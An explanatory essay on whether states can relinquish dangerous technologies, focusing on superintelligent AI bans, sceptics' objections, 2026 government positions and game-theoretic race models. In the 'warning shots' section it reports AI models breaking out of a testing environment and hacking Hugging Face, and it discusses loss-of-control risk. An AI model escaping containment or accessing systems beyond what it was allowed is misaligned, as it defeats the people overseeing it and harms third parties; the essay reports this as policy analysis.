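# Can the World Give Up a Dangerous Technology? Coordination, Enforcement and the Risk of Secret Development

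## What does it mean to relinquish a technology?

Relinquishment is a deliberate decision not to develop a technology, or to stop developing it, because of its dangers. Biological weapons are the usual example. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries to do the same, and in 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention made that restraint a treaty obligation. Because the definition includes the motive, a government that cancels a project because it costs too much has not relinquished the technology. Real decisions often mix concerns about danger and cost, so some historical cases are hard to classify.

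Artificial intelligence has made relinquishment a current political issue. Some researchers and legislators want governments to forbid superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, before anyone builds it. Sceptics reply that governments could not carry out such a ban even if it were a good idea. Sceptics made much the same argument a quarter of a century ago, when the debate also covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale.

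Relinquishment can be broad or fine-grained. Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as all research towards general AI. Fine-grained relinquishment, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil prefers, means giving up only the most dangerous applications or lines of work while the rest of the field continues.

Several other policies often accompany relinquishment but differ from it. Regulation lets the work go on under conditions, such as a licence or a safety test. Non-proliferation is meant to stop a technology from spreading to new holders while existing holders keep theirs. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. A moratorium is a halt meant to end after a set time or once stated conditions are met. One law can combine these policies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce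 Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill for the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently (relinquishment), pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules (a moratorium), and have the agency review models after that (regulation).

A ban also needs an object, and the choice of object matters a good deal for whether anyone can enforce it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across a wide variety of tasks. The proposals they collected, together with the biological weapons case and one recent bill, supply an example for each stage at which a ban can apply:

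- **Research.** The American judge Richard Posner proposed that a federal board review scientific projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.
- **Development.** The United States gave up developing biological weapons but, as the sociologist James Hughes pointed out, neither it nor any other country gave up peaceful work such as vaccine research.
- **Production.** The computer scientist Anthony Berglas suggested outlawing the manufacture of more powerful processors.
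- **Possession.** Berglas also wanted governments to destroy existing processors. He later changed his mind and concluded that restricting hardware would not work.
- **Use.** ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft for the British Parliament, would prohibit the "operation" of superintelligent systems as well as their development and deployment, so it would reach someone in Britain who ran a system built abroad.

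Bans on the early stages are the most thorough and the hardest to police. Research can take place in an office and leave little trace, whereas inspectors can visit a factory or a stockpile. A ban on use alone is easier to accept, but it leaves every party able to break it at short notice.

### Joy's argument

Calls to stop a technology for the sake of human survival are older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines before they could destroy humanity. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose main subject was genetic engineering, suggested stopping AGI research and pointed to societies that had turned away from technologies.

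Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, did the most to shape the modern debate. In *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), he compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with three emerging technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, scarce raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Governments did most of this work in their own laboratories. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, an engineered microbe or a self-replicating machine might also multiply after its release, so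 an accident could do as much damage as an attack.

Joy considered and rejected two ways of living with this danger, settling space and building defensive shields. Settling space would leave most people behind, and those who left might face the same problems. Joy had concluded from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for stopping Soviet missiles, that complete protection was unrealistic even against a known weapon. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself. Joy therefore called limiting development, and with it the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, "the only realistic alternative".

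Reasoning by elimination can show at most that the world needs relinquishment, so Joy needed separate grounds for thinking it possible. He relied mainly on the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States had recognised that it would be safer without them, because they would take enormous effort to create and others could then copy them easily. This precedent is more hopeful than it may look, because it rests on self-interest and requires no unusual virtue. Joy also thought verification (checking whether parties keep an agreement) was a difficult but solvable problem. He expected it to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to report their own colleagues.

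The features that make the case for a ban so pressing also, to a large extent, make it hard to enforce, a tension Joy saw only in part. Joy acknowledged that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment serve peaceful and harmful ends, so military work is hard to separate from commercial work. Joy therefore judged the situation of 1945 simpler than that of 2000. Yet even in that simpler situation, an American plan to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency failed. And if small groups really can do the dangerous work with knowledge alone, inspectors have very little to look for.

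### The verdict of 2015 and what has changed

Sotala and Yampolskiy firmly rejected proposals to relinquish AGI as unviable. They found no case in which a society had permanently given up a similarly general, multi-use technology, and no theoretical reason to expect this to change. They viewed regulation more favorably, because many technologies had been successfully regulated internationally and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

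The historical half of this verdict deserves some caution, because few technologies are as general as AGI and serious attempts to give one up must be fewer still. The absence of successes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if governments had tried often and failed. "For good" is also a strict standard, since a ban that held for fifty years and then collapsed would count as a failure.

That judgement also reflected its time. When Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote, mainstream academic opinion did not treat AGI as a serious threat, and they expected little regulation in the near future, let alone a ban. By September 2026, proposals to ban superintelligent AI had reached legislatures in both Britain and the United States, amid growing fear of systems escaping human control (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers backed a bill introduced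 by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, but the government did not (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, noted that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) considered the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A ban now has political interest that it lacked in 2015, but the doubts about agreement and enforcement are largely unchanged.

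### The sceptic's case

Joy's essay drew a reply almost at once from a think tank that favoured using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero and gave reasons that critics of bans have repeated ever since. With some later additions, the case runs as follows:

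1. Governments will not want to abandon the field.
2. Even governments that want to abandon it will fail to agree.
3. If they do agree, some will cheat, and the others will not detect the cheating or will not punish it.
4. The work that survives the ban will be secret, less careful and in worse hands.

A ban is therefore futile, or actually harmful.

The first premise rests on how much people and countries stand to gain from the technology. The Extropy Institute argued that the world's people would never renounce technologies that offered medical and material benefits along with military power, and that many people badly needed those benefits. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that restraint in one country could encourage others to speed up work on AGI, because the first country to develop it might gain an immense advantage.

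They pointed to the slow progress of nuclear disarmament and climate policy as examples of countries failing to agree, and warned that a single country's refusal might be enough for catastrophe. Opinion in their survey was divided on whether countries would cooperate. The researcher Carl Shulman thought AGI might be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual, while the physicist Mark Gubrud expected automation to make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder.

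The economist James Miller argued that every nation would gain from avoiding an AGI race, but that secret programmes would be so easy to run that most nations might break a treaty anyway. His argument assumes that AGI research is easy to hide, and the Sotala and Yampolskiy survey also contains reasons to doubt this. Advanced research tends to require large investments that outsiders might notice. The writer Gwern Branwen observed that progress in computing relies on a few expensive chip factories, which regulators could easily find and which no one could build in secret. If that is right, AI has a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments could control it, and resembles nuclear weapons more than Joy supposed.

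The last premise implies that a ban would be dangerous as well as useless. The Extropy Institute held that a partial ban would amount to "disarming the responsible" and leave the technology to people with worse intentions. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle raised a similar objection to Joy, and Hughes argued that outlawing a technology merely moves it to other countries.

To show that a complete ban is futile, a sceptic needs only one capable state that refuses to join, or that joins and cheats successfully. A defender of the ban has to deal with three separate but related obstacles: states may not want a ban, may fail to negotiate one, or may cheat without being caught. States that expect others to cheat have less reason to sign, so better inspection would make an agreement easier to reach as well as safer. A government that came to believe the technology might kill its own citizens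 would have less reason to want it or to cheat.

The claim that a ban would leave the technology in worse hands depends more on the sceptics' other claims. It requires some development to continue despite the ban, so it fails wherever governments can find violators and stop them. It is also hard to reconcile with an extreme version of the claim that governments will not want to stop, because if no government gives up the technology, there is no ban to push anyone into hiding. The harm that sceptics fear arises when some countries or companies stop and others carry on.

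### Three senses of "feasible"

Much of the disagreement depends on what a ban has to achieve. In the strictest sense, a ban is feasible only if nobody ever develops the technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy applied something close to this standard when they looked for a technology that had been given up permanently. A ban might instead count as feasible if it delays the technology for long enough. For example, their survey mentions a proposal by Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues that governments might outlaw AGI only until they had found ways to handle the conflict between human and robot values.

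In the third sense, relinquishing a technology means making the risk of disaster lower than it would be without the ban, even if some violations continue. Joy reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. He suggested that cutting the world's arsenals to 100 warheads would remove the threat of extinction, though it would not abolish the bomb.

On this last reading, the worry about worse hands depends on how many projects a ban ends and how much more dangerous it makes the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten open projects each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is a little under 10%. Suppose a ban then ends eight of them and drives the other two into secrecy, where haste and poor oversight triple the danger of each. The combined chance falls to about 6%, so the ban has helped even though two projects broke it. If secrecy instead makes each project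 six times as dangerous, the combined chance rises to about 12% and the sceptic is right. The break-even point is roughly a fivefold increase in danger.

The calculation treats the surviving projects as no more likely to succeed than before. A covert programme with fewer people and less equipment might take much longer to produce anything dangerous, or never get there. A ban could then delay the technology by years even while somebody was breaking it.

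## Why are governments unwilling to abandon whole fields of technology?

Sceptics start with the reasons a government has to refuse before it negotiates with anyone. A government that gives up a whole field of technology loses whatever benefits the field would have brought, and that loss is usually easier to see than the danger. Competition with other states makes governments even less willing to give up a field, but several of their reasons for refusing would apply even if they had no rivals.

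### What a ban would cost

Governments find military strength the hardest thing to give up. After the Second World War many scientists and peace activists proposed that every country renounce nuclear weapons. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, attributed their failure to the nuclear powers' view of their own security and to the lack of a world body strong enough to enforce a ban.

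Many military uses of AI are routine, which makes them harder to give up than a bomb. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that the American military would abandon its AI planning and scheduling software, which it needed to use its resources effectively. Most military AI at the time did back-office work of this kind, so a general ban would have disrupted logistics as well as any robot weapons. Goertzel and Pitt were building an AGI themselves and had their own reasons to dislike a ban, but their point about logistics doesn't depend on those reasons.

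Abandoning these fields would mean losing civilian benefits as well as military ones, because most of them are dual-use. Hughes expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI to bring cures for diseases, new sources of energy and cleaner factories. He also pointed out that the same technologies may protect against natural dangers such as new epidemics and asteroid impacts. He suggested that, over several decades, giving up these technologies might be riskier than developing them.

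Governments have usually dealt with dual use by allowing some uses of a technology and banning others. Although reactors can supply material for bombs, governments did not try to abolish nuclear power. In 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee peaceful uses, and the agency later increasingly investigated states that might be using power stations as cover for a weapons programme. Hughes concluded from the nuclear, biological and chemical record that complete prohibition of a dual-use technology had never been politically feasible. That is a fair conclusion about whole fields, but not about the weapons made from them, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons.

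Fear of cheating also leads governments to continue dangerous research. A total ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would stop the development of vaccines, antibiotics and detectors, leaving a country that obeyed it with no defence against one that did not. The administration of George W. Bush used this argument in 2001, along with the need to protect commercial secrets, when it rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty. The United States remained a member of the convention and refused only the inspection protocol, although Hughes described the decision as a withdrawal. It had given up biological weapons thirty years earlier but still valued the related research enough to keep inspectors out.

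### Where would the line go?

A ban on biological weapons can exempt vaccines because people can broadly tell a weapon from a vaccine. Hughes thought AGI research had no such line between safe and dangerous work, an objection that Sotala and Yampolskiy recorded in their survey. Goertzel and Pitt developed the objection in detail. They believed that AGI differs from narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, but they could not turn the difference into a test that a regulator could apply. A workshop of a dozen AGI specialists had tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion, and an earlier workshop with naval research funding had made even less progress.

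Their examples are ordinary uses of software and robots. A regulator would have to decide how clever a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot could become before it counted as a step towards AGI, and stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better learning algorithm. Search engines already used language processing that might one day contribute to AGI, yet it was hard to imagine the US government ordering Google to return to the search technology of 1997.

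Goertzel and Pitt found hardly any cases of an advanced economy slowing a technology that had all four of these features of AGI: a vague definition, obvious near-term benefits, uses in many industries, and dangers that were still speculative. Governments had slowed nuclear power, but it was clearly defined, had fairly modest economic benefits, belonged to one industry, and posed immediate risks.

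The difficulty of defining dangerous research is a weaker objection to a ban than it first appears, because legislators often draw rough lines. A speed limit, for example, does not mark the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. A regulator could use a compute threshold (a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train an AI model) or another measurable proxy, and accept that it would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. Vagueness does the most damage while the law is still being debated, because firms with harmless products also have reason to oppose the ban if nobody knows where the line will fall.

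### Certain costs and disputed harms

The costs of a ban begin at once, and the people who bear them know it. The benefit is avoiding a disaster, but a government may never learn whether the disaster would have happened without the ban. The decision therefore depends heavily on the estimated danger, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a ten-year ban costs a country 2% of its national income each year, or a fifth of one year's income in total. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost it fifty years' income and that the ban halves the chance of one. The ban is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.8%. A minister who puts that chance at 1% should support the ban, while one who puts it at 0.5% should oppose it, and no evidence now available is precise enough to show which estimate is better.

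The result also depends on what others do and how far ahead a leader looks. If foreign laboratories carry on and the ban removes only a tenth of the danger, the break-even chance rises from 0.8% to 4%. A leader who considers only a four-year term sees costs of 8% of a year's income and, if the danger lies beyond that term, no benefit.

International trade rules can also discourage governments from giving up a technology by requiring them to prove it is unsafe, which nobody can do for a technology that does not yet exist. When Hughes wrote, the World Trade Organization was completing a ruling that the European Union had no grounds to restrict imports of genetically modified crops because it had not shown them to be unsafe. He expected the ruling to set a similarly high bar for restrictions on nanomaterials.

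Industry lobbying adds to the pressure on governments, though companies don't all want the same thing. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that lobbying strongly affects legislation and that some established interests would gain from slower AGI development while others would lose. The AI industry divided in much this way in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the request. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the industry's chips, called the fears overblown. However, Amodei asked companies to slow development rather than end it, and none of these firms has an interest in permanently losing its main product.

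Once people use a technology every day, it becomes harder to give up each year. Goertzel and Pitt thought that Wall Street firms would never give up their AI trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs. People can also come to depend on a technology without deciding to. Sotala and Yampolskiy described APACHE, a program that advises doctors on treatment. Its critics feared that as doctors came to trust it, they would follow its advice routinely and find it difficult to challenge, until in practice the program dictated clinical decisions. A government that waits for firm evidence of danger may therefore find that hospitals, banks and the army can no longer work without the technology it wants to ban.

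### Is development inevitable anyway?

Some writers go further and hold that what governments want hardly matters in the long run. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes a cautious version of this idea, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. If this condition refers to science as a whole, the conjecture implies that a ban on one field will eventually fail as long as research continues in others. But the conjecture sets no date, so a ban that lasted three hundred years would be consistent with it. *The Future of Humanity*, one of the works in which Bostrom set out the conjecture, also observes that the growing scale of human organisation has created new opportunities for coordination.

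In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody chooses. They compared civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

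Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both took telephone designs to the patent office, and the designs were nearly identical. Barnett and colleagues saw the same pattern in AI. They estimated that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They added that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, had both developed irrigation, currency, bureaucracy and cities on a grid.

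Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, compared this view in *Technocalvinism* to the doctrine that God has decided who will be saved before anyone is born. Drago answered the Aztec example by pointing out that Mesoamericans did not use carts, although they put wheels on children's toys and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation for the lack of carts is that Mesoamericans had no suitable draught animals. Drago replied that people can push a handcart, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them with packs instead of using them to pull carts.

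In *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological determinism in general, Matthijs Maas examines the reasons defenders of inevitability often give for dismissing such early societies as too remote to matter, and finds none of them satisfactory. Anyone who defines a civilisation by its stone monuments and standing armies, for example, cannot then cite them as proof that all civilisations converge. The surviving record is also biased. In the second century the Kushan rulers built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Historians also cannot restrict the evidence to the inventions that led to industry, because they disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else was decisive.

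Maas accepted that recent societies are a better guide to the present than ancient ones, so the Aztecs' lack of carts is only limited evidence about modern governments. The Aztecs had no neighbour with wagons to copy or fear, but a modern government that passed over an equally useful device would see it in use abroad within a few years.

A more basic problem with using simultaneous discovery as an argument against bans is that nobody tried to stop the aluminium process or the telephone, so these cases cannot show that restraint fails. They show that an invention seldom depends on one person, so stopping a single inventor will achieve little. But even if several people could invent the same thing, a law can still affect how much money they can raise, how soon they finish and what anyone may do with the result. The examples also include only inventions that somebody made, because ideas that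 nobody pursued leave no patent filings to compare.

Barnett and colleagues offered some evidence about deliberate restraint. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years. But Britain and the United States were each acting alone, and each was trying to keep a technology from others rather than give it up. These cases show that an advantage is hard to monopolise, which makes non-proliferation difficult, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that all its leading holders want to stop.

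Nuclear weapons are stronger evidence, and Barnett and colleagues rested their final claim on cases of that kind. They argued that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They excluded nuclear power because good substitutes exist, and human cloning because any competitive benefit would take decades to arrive. Drago objected that this claim retreats from the original one and is impossible to refute, because whenever people leave a possible technology undeveloped, a determinist can say that its advantages were not decisive. The objection no longer applies if someone judges the advantage beforehand, by what governments expect from the technology and how much they are spending on it, and AI would easily qualify by those measures.

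This narrower claim is about incentives, and simultaneous discovery adds little to it. It also assumes that whoever builds the technology will be able to control it, since a system that escapes its makers gives them no lasting advantage. Barnett and colleagues accepted that delaying the technology or regulating its use might be possible, which is much of what people who want a ban to gain time are asking for.

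Drago also used the history of AI to show that choices affect timing. Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although few of its staff expected it to succeed. Drago thought such decisions had brought general AI decades closer. If so, its arrival date was never fixed. But slowing a technology down requires agreement from nearly everyone able to build it, while a single group can speed it up.

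### Where governments stood in late 2026

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, US President Donald Trump dismissed proposals for international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming, and he had earlier called the threat to human existence a "hoax". In terms of the worked example, he put the benefits very high and the danger close to zero, and no ban could be justified with those estimates.

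The Trump administration objected to sharing control of AI with other countries, but it kept plenty of control over AI companies for itself. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quoted Trump's promise to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice. Roytburg noted that Trump had boasted of criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

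China's stated position is more favorable to international rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control and supported work through the United Nations. It also opposed attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, at a time when the United States was restricting its access to advanced chips. Roytburg reported that neither China nor the United States joined the more than 20 governments, most of them in Europe, that called for binding rules on the safety of advanced AI shortly before the 2026 General Assembly.

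*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led that group of countries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for "responsible pacing" and proposed an international system for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He reminded the Assembly that Cold War rivals had recognised a common need to manage the nuclear danger. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called for regulation of AI and the large technology companies.

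None of these leaders proposed giving up the field, and some wanted a larger share of it. French President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls and, in the same week, invited other countries to pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model. According to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), his reason was that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. A country that is behind might preserve its independence if everyone halted, but it might also do so by catching up, which doesn't require anyone else's consent.

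Britain moved closest to a limit. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He will use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) listed its four guardrails:

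- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This is regulation, and the fourth guardrail is based on the assumption that development will continue. The first could be much stricter than it looks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, a day before Burnham spoke, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A government that strictly enforced the first guardrail would have to forbid any powerful system that failed it. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He also set up a Cabinet committee, which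 he chairs, to unlock AI's opportunities as well as to manage it safely.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, suggest how long even a narrow limit can take. In September 2026 Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials asked for negotiations on a binding treaty. That November, after 13 years of talks, governments decided to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have long resisted binding rules. The delay is probably due as much to the reluctance of major military powers as to slow diplomacy, but AI developers will keep working while governments negotiate.

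### Do warning shots change minds?

A warning shot is an accident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to act. If a slight change in the estimated chance of disaster can reverse a government's decision, such an accident might persuade it to give up a technology when years of argument have not. Goertzel and Pitt considered a related event, an "AGI Sputnik", meaning an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is near. They expected it to make a ban less likely, because some countries might prohibit the technology but others would continue for the benefits, and development would move faster than negotiations. But if progress stalled after the breakthrough, they thought governments might have time to build treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

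The summer of 2026 was a partial test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Anthropic and Google reported incidents of their own. In September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and the European-led declaration came the same day. Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

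The break-ins did not change Trump's position. They were part of the reason Burnham changed his, but he had also heard directly from Amodei and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he suspected that people using AI tools were behind a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Governments that already worried about AI took the incidents as grounds for faster action, while the US government, which had the most influence over the leading companies, carried on as before.

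One explanation is that an accident of this sort makes the technology look both more dangerous and more useful. An AI system that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers has shown that its makers cannot contain it, but also what it could do to an enemy's computers. A defence ministry may be swayed more by the military potential than by the danger. The incidents were also fairly mild, as they involved intrusions into computer systems and no mass casualties. An accident that killed thousands of people might have a very different effect.

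Even after the break-ins, campaigners did not call for abandoning AI. Aguirre asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar unsafe ones from its market. He wanted to halt development of only the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He wanted work to continue on controllable tools that cure diseases and help with scientific discovery.

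## Why do rival states fail to agree even when all would gain?

Suppose two rival governments have overcome these doubts. Each thinks the technology is dangerous and would prefer that neither had it rather than both. They may still both build it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this can happen and when it doesn't have to.

### The prisoner's dilemma

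Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to abstain from the technology or develop it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is overall for each state, with A's payoff first.

| | B abstains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A develops** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 5 by developing and 3 by abstaining. If B develops, A gets 1 by developing and 0 by abstaining. A does better by developing in both cases, so it doesn't have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way. Both develop and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained.

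Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other. Better communication does not solve the dilemma, because even if A and B agreed that joint restraint is best and signed a treaty, each would still gain by breaking it. The payoffs have to change, for example through a reliable penalty of more than 2 points for any state that develops the technology.

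### Can the threat of retaliation keep the peace?

States deal with each other for decades, so they have something to lose by cheating. Suppose A and B play the same game every year, and each abstains until the other cheats, then develops for ever. The discount factor, δ, is the value a government puts today on a point it will receive next year. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient governments.

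Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government that cares about next year at least half as much as this year will therefore keep its word. Most governments are probably that patient, but the condition assumes that the other side notices cheating within a year. If B takes four years to notice, A collects 5 points four times before the punishment starts. The condition then becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, which means A must care about next year at least about 84% as much as this year. Inspection shortens the delay, so less patient governments can cooperate.

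The bargain also depends on having no known end date. If both sides know which year will be the last, neither has any reason to abstain in that year, because no punishment can follow. Knowing this, neither has a reason to abstain in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when cheating can bring a decisive victory. If the state that develops alone becomes so superior that it collects 5 points every year while its rival gets 0 and cannot retaliate, cheating is worth 5/(1 − δ). That is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from mutual restraint for every value of δ. Patience no longer helps, because a more patient government values the permanent prize more. This is the main reason to doubt that the ordinary logic of long relationships applies to superintelligence.

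Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries in which AGI may arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from improving AI. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if both gain more in the meantime from mutual caution than from mutual haste. As arrival becomes more likely, the prize of AGI outweighs those returns. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while the technology still looks distant, but governments also see the least need for one then.

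### The assurance problem

The situation is very different if the payoffs change slightly, so that joint restraint is worth 4 to each state and developing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the technology might destroy its owner. If both develop, each gets 2, and a state that abstains alone still gets 0.

Neither state now wants to cheat if it trusts the other, since 4 is better than 3. But a state that expects its rival to develop the technology will develop it too, since 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance problem or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two stable outcomes, and mutual fear can keep both states in the worse one.

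If A believes that B will abstain with probability *p*, abstaining is worth 4*p* to A on average, and developing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Abstaining is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will develop the technology, even though it would prefer that nobody had it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition in 1978 as both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance problem. Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten its neighbours into arming. States in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties, because each would cheat even on a partner it trusted completely. In an assurance problem they need only reassurance, which inspectors can provide by confirming that the other side has stopped.

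### Leaders' beliefs decide which game it is

The payoffs depend on what leaders believe about the value of winning and the danger to themselves. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the point at which a race to build superintelligence stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, the payoff is zero if nobody builds it. A state that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control of the system and loses *D* if it loses control, which happens with probability *q*. Building alone is better than joint restraint only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. Once *q* rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*), the dilemma becomes an assurance problem.

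If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense once the chance of disaster reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. The essay was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thought restraint made sense only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

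The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, which is what most worries advocates of racing. A worse loss cannot turn an assurance problem back into a dilemma, but it does mean that a state must trust its rival more before it abstains. If the lone abstainer in the earlier example gets −6 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 89% sure that its rival will abstain, up from 67%. An agreement that is possible in theory can therefore require more confidence than any inspector could provide.

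Both governments also have to see the danger. Suppose A's leaders think they are in an assurance problem, while B's leaders think the technology is safe and see a prisoner's dilemma. B will develop whatever A does. A can predict this, so it develops too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. One sceptical government is enough to start a race with a frightened one, so President Trump's dismissal of the danger in September 2026 matters for Chinese decisions as well as American ones. Even if both governments are frightened, each must also know that the other is.

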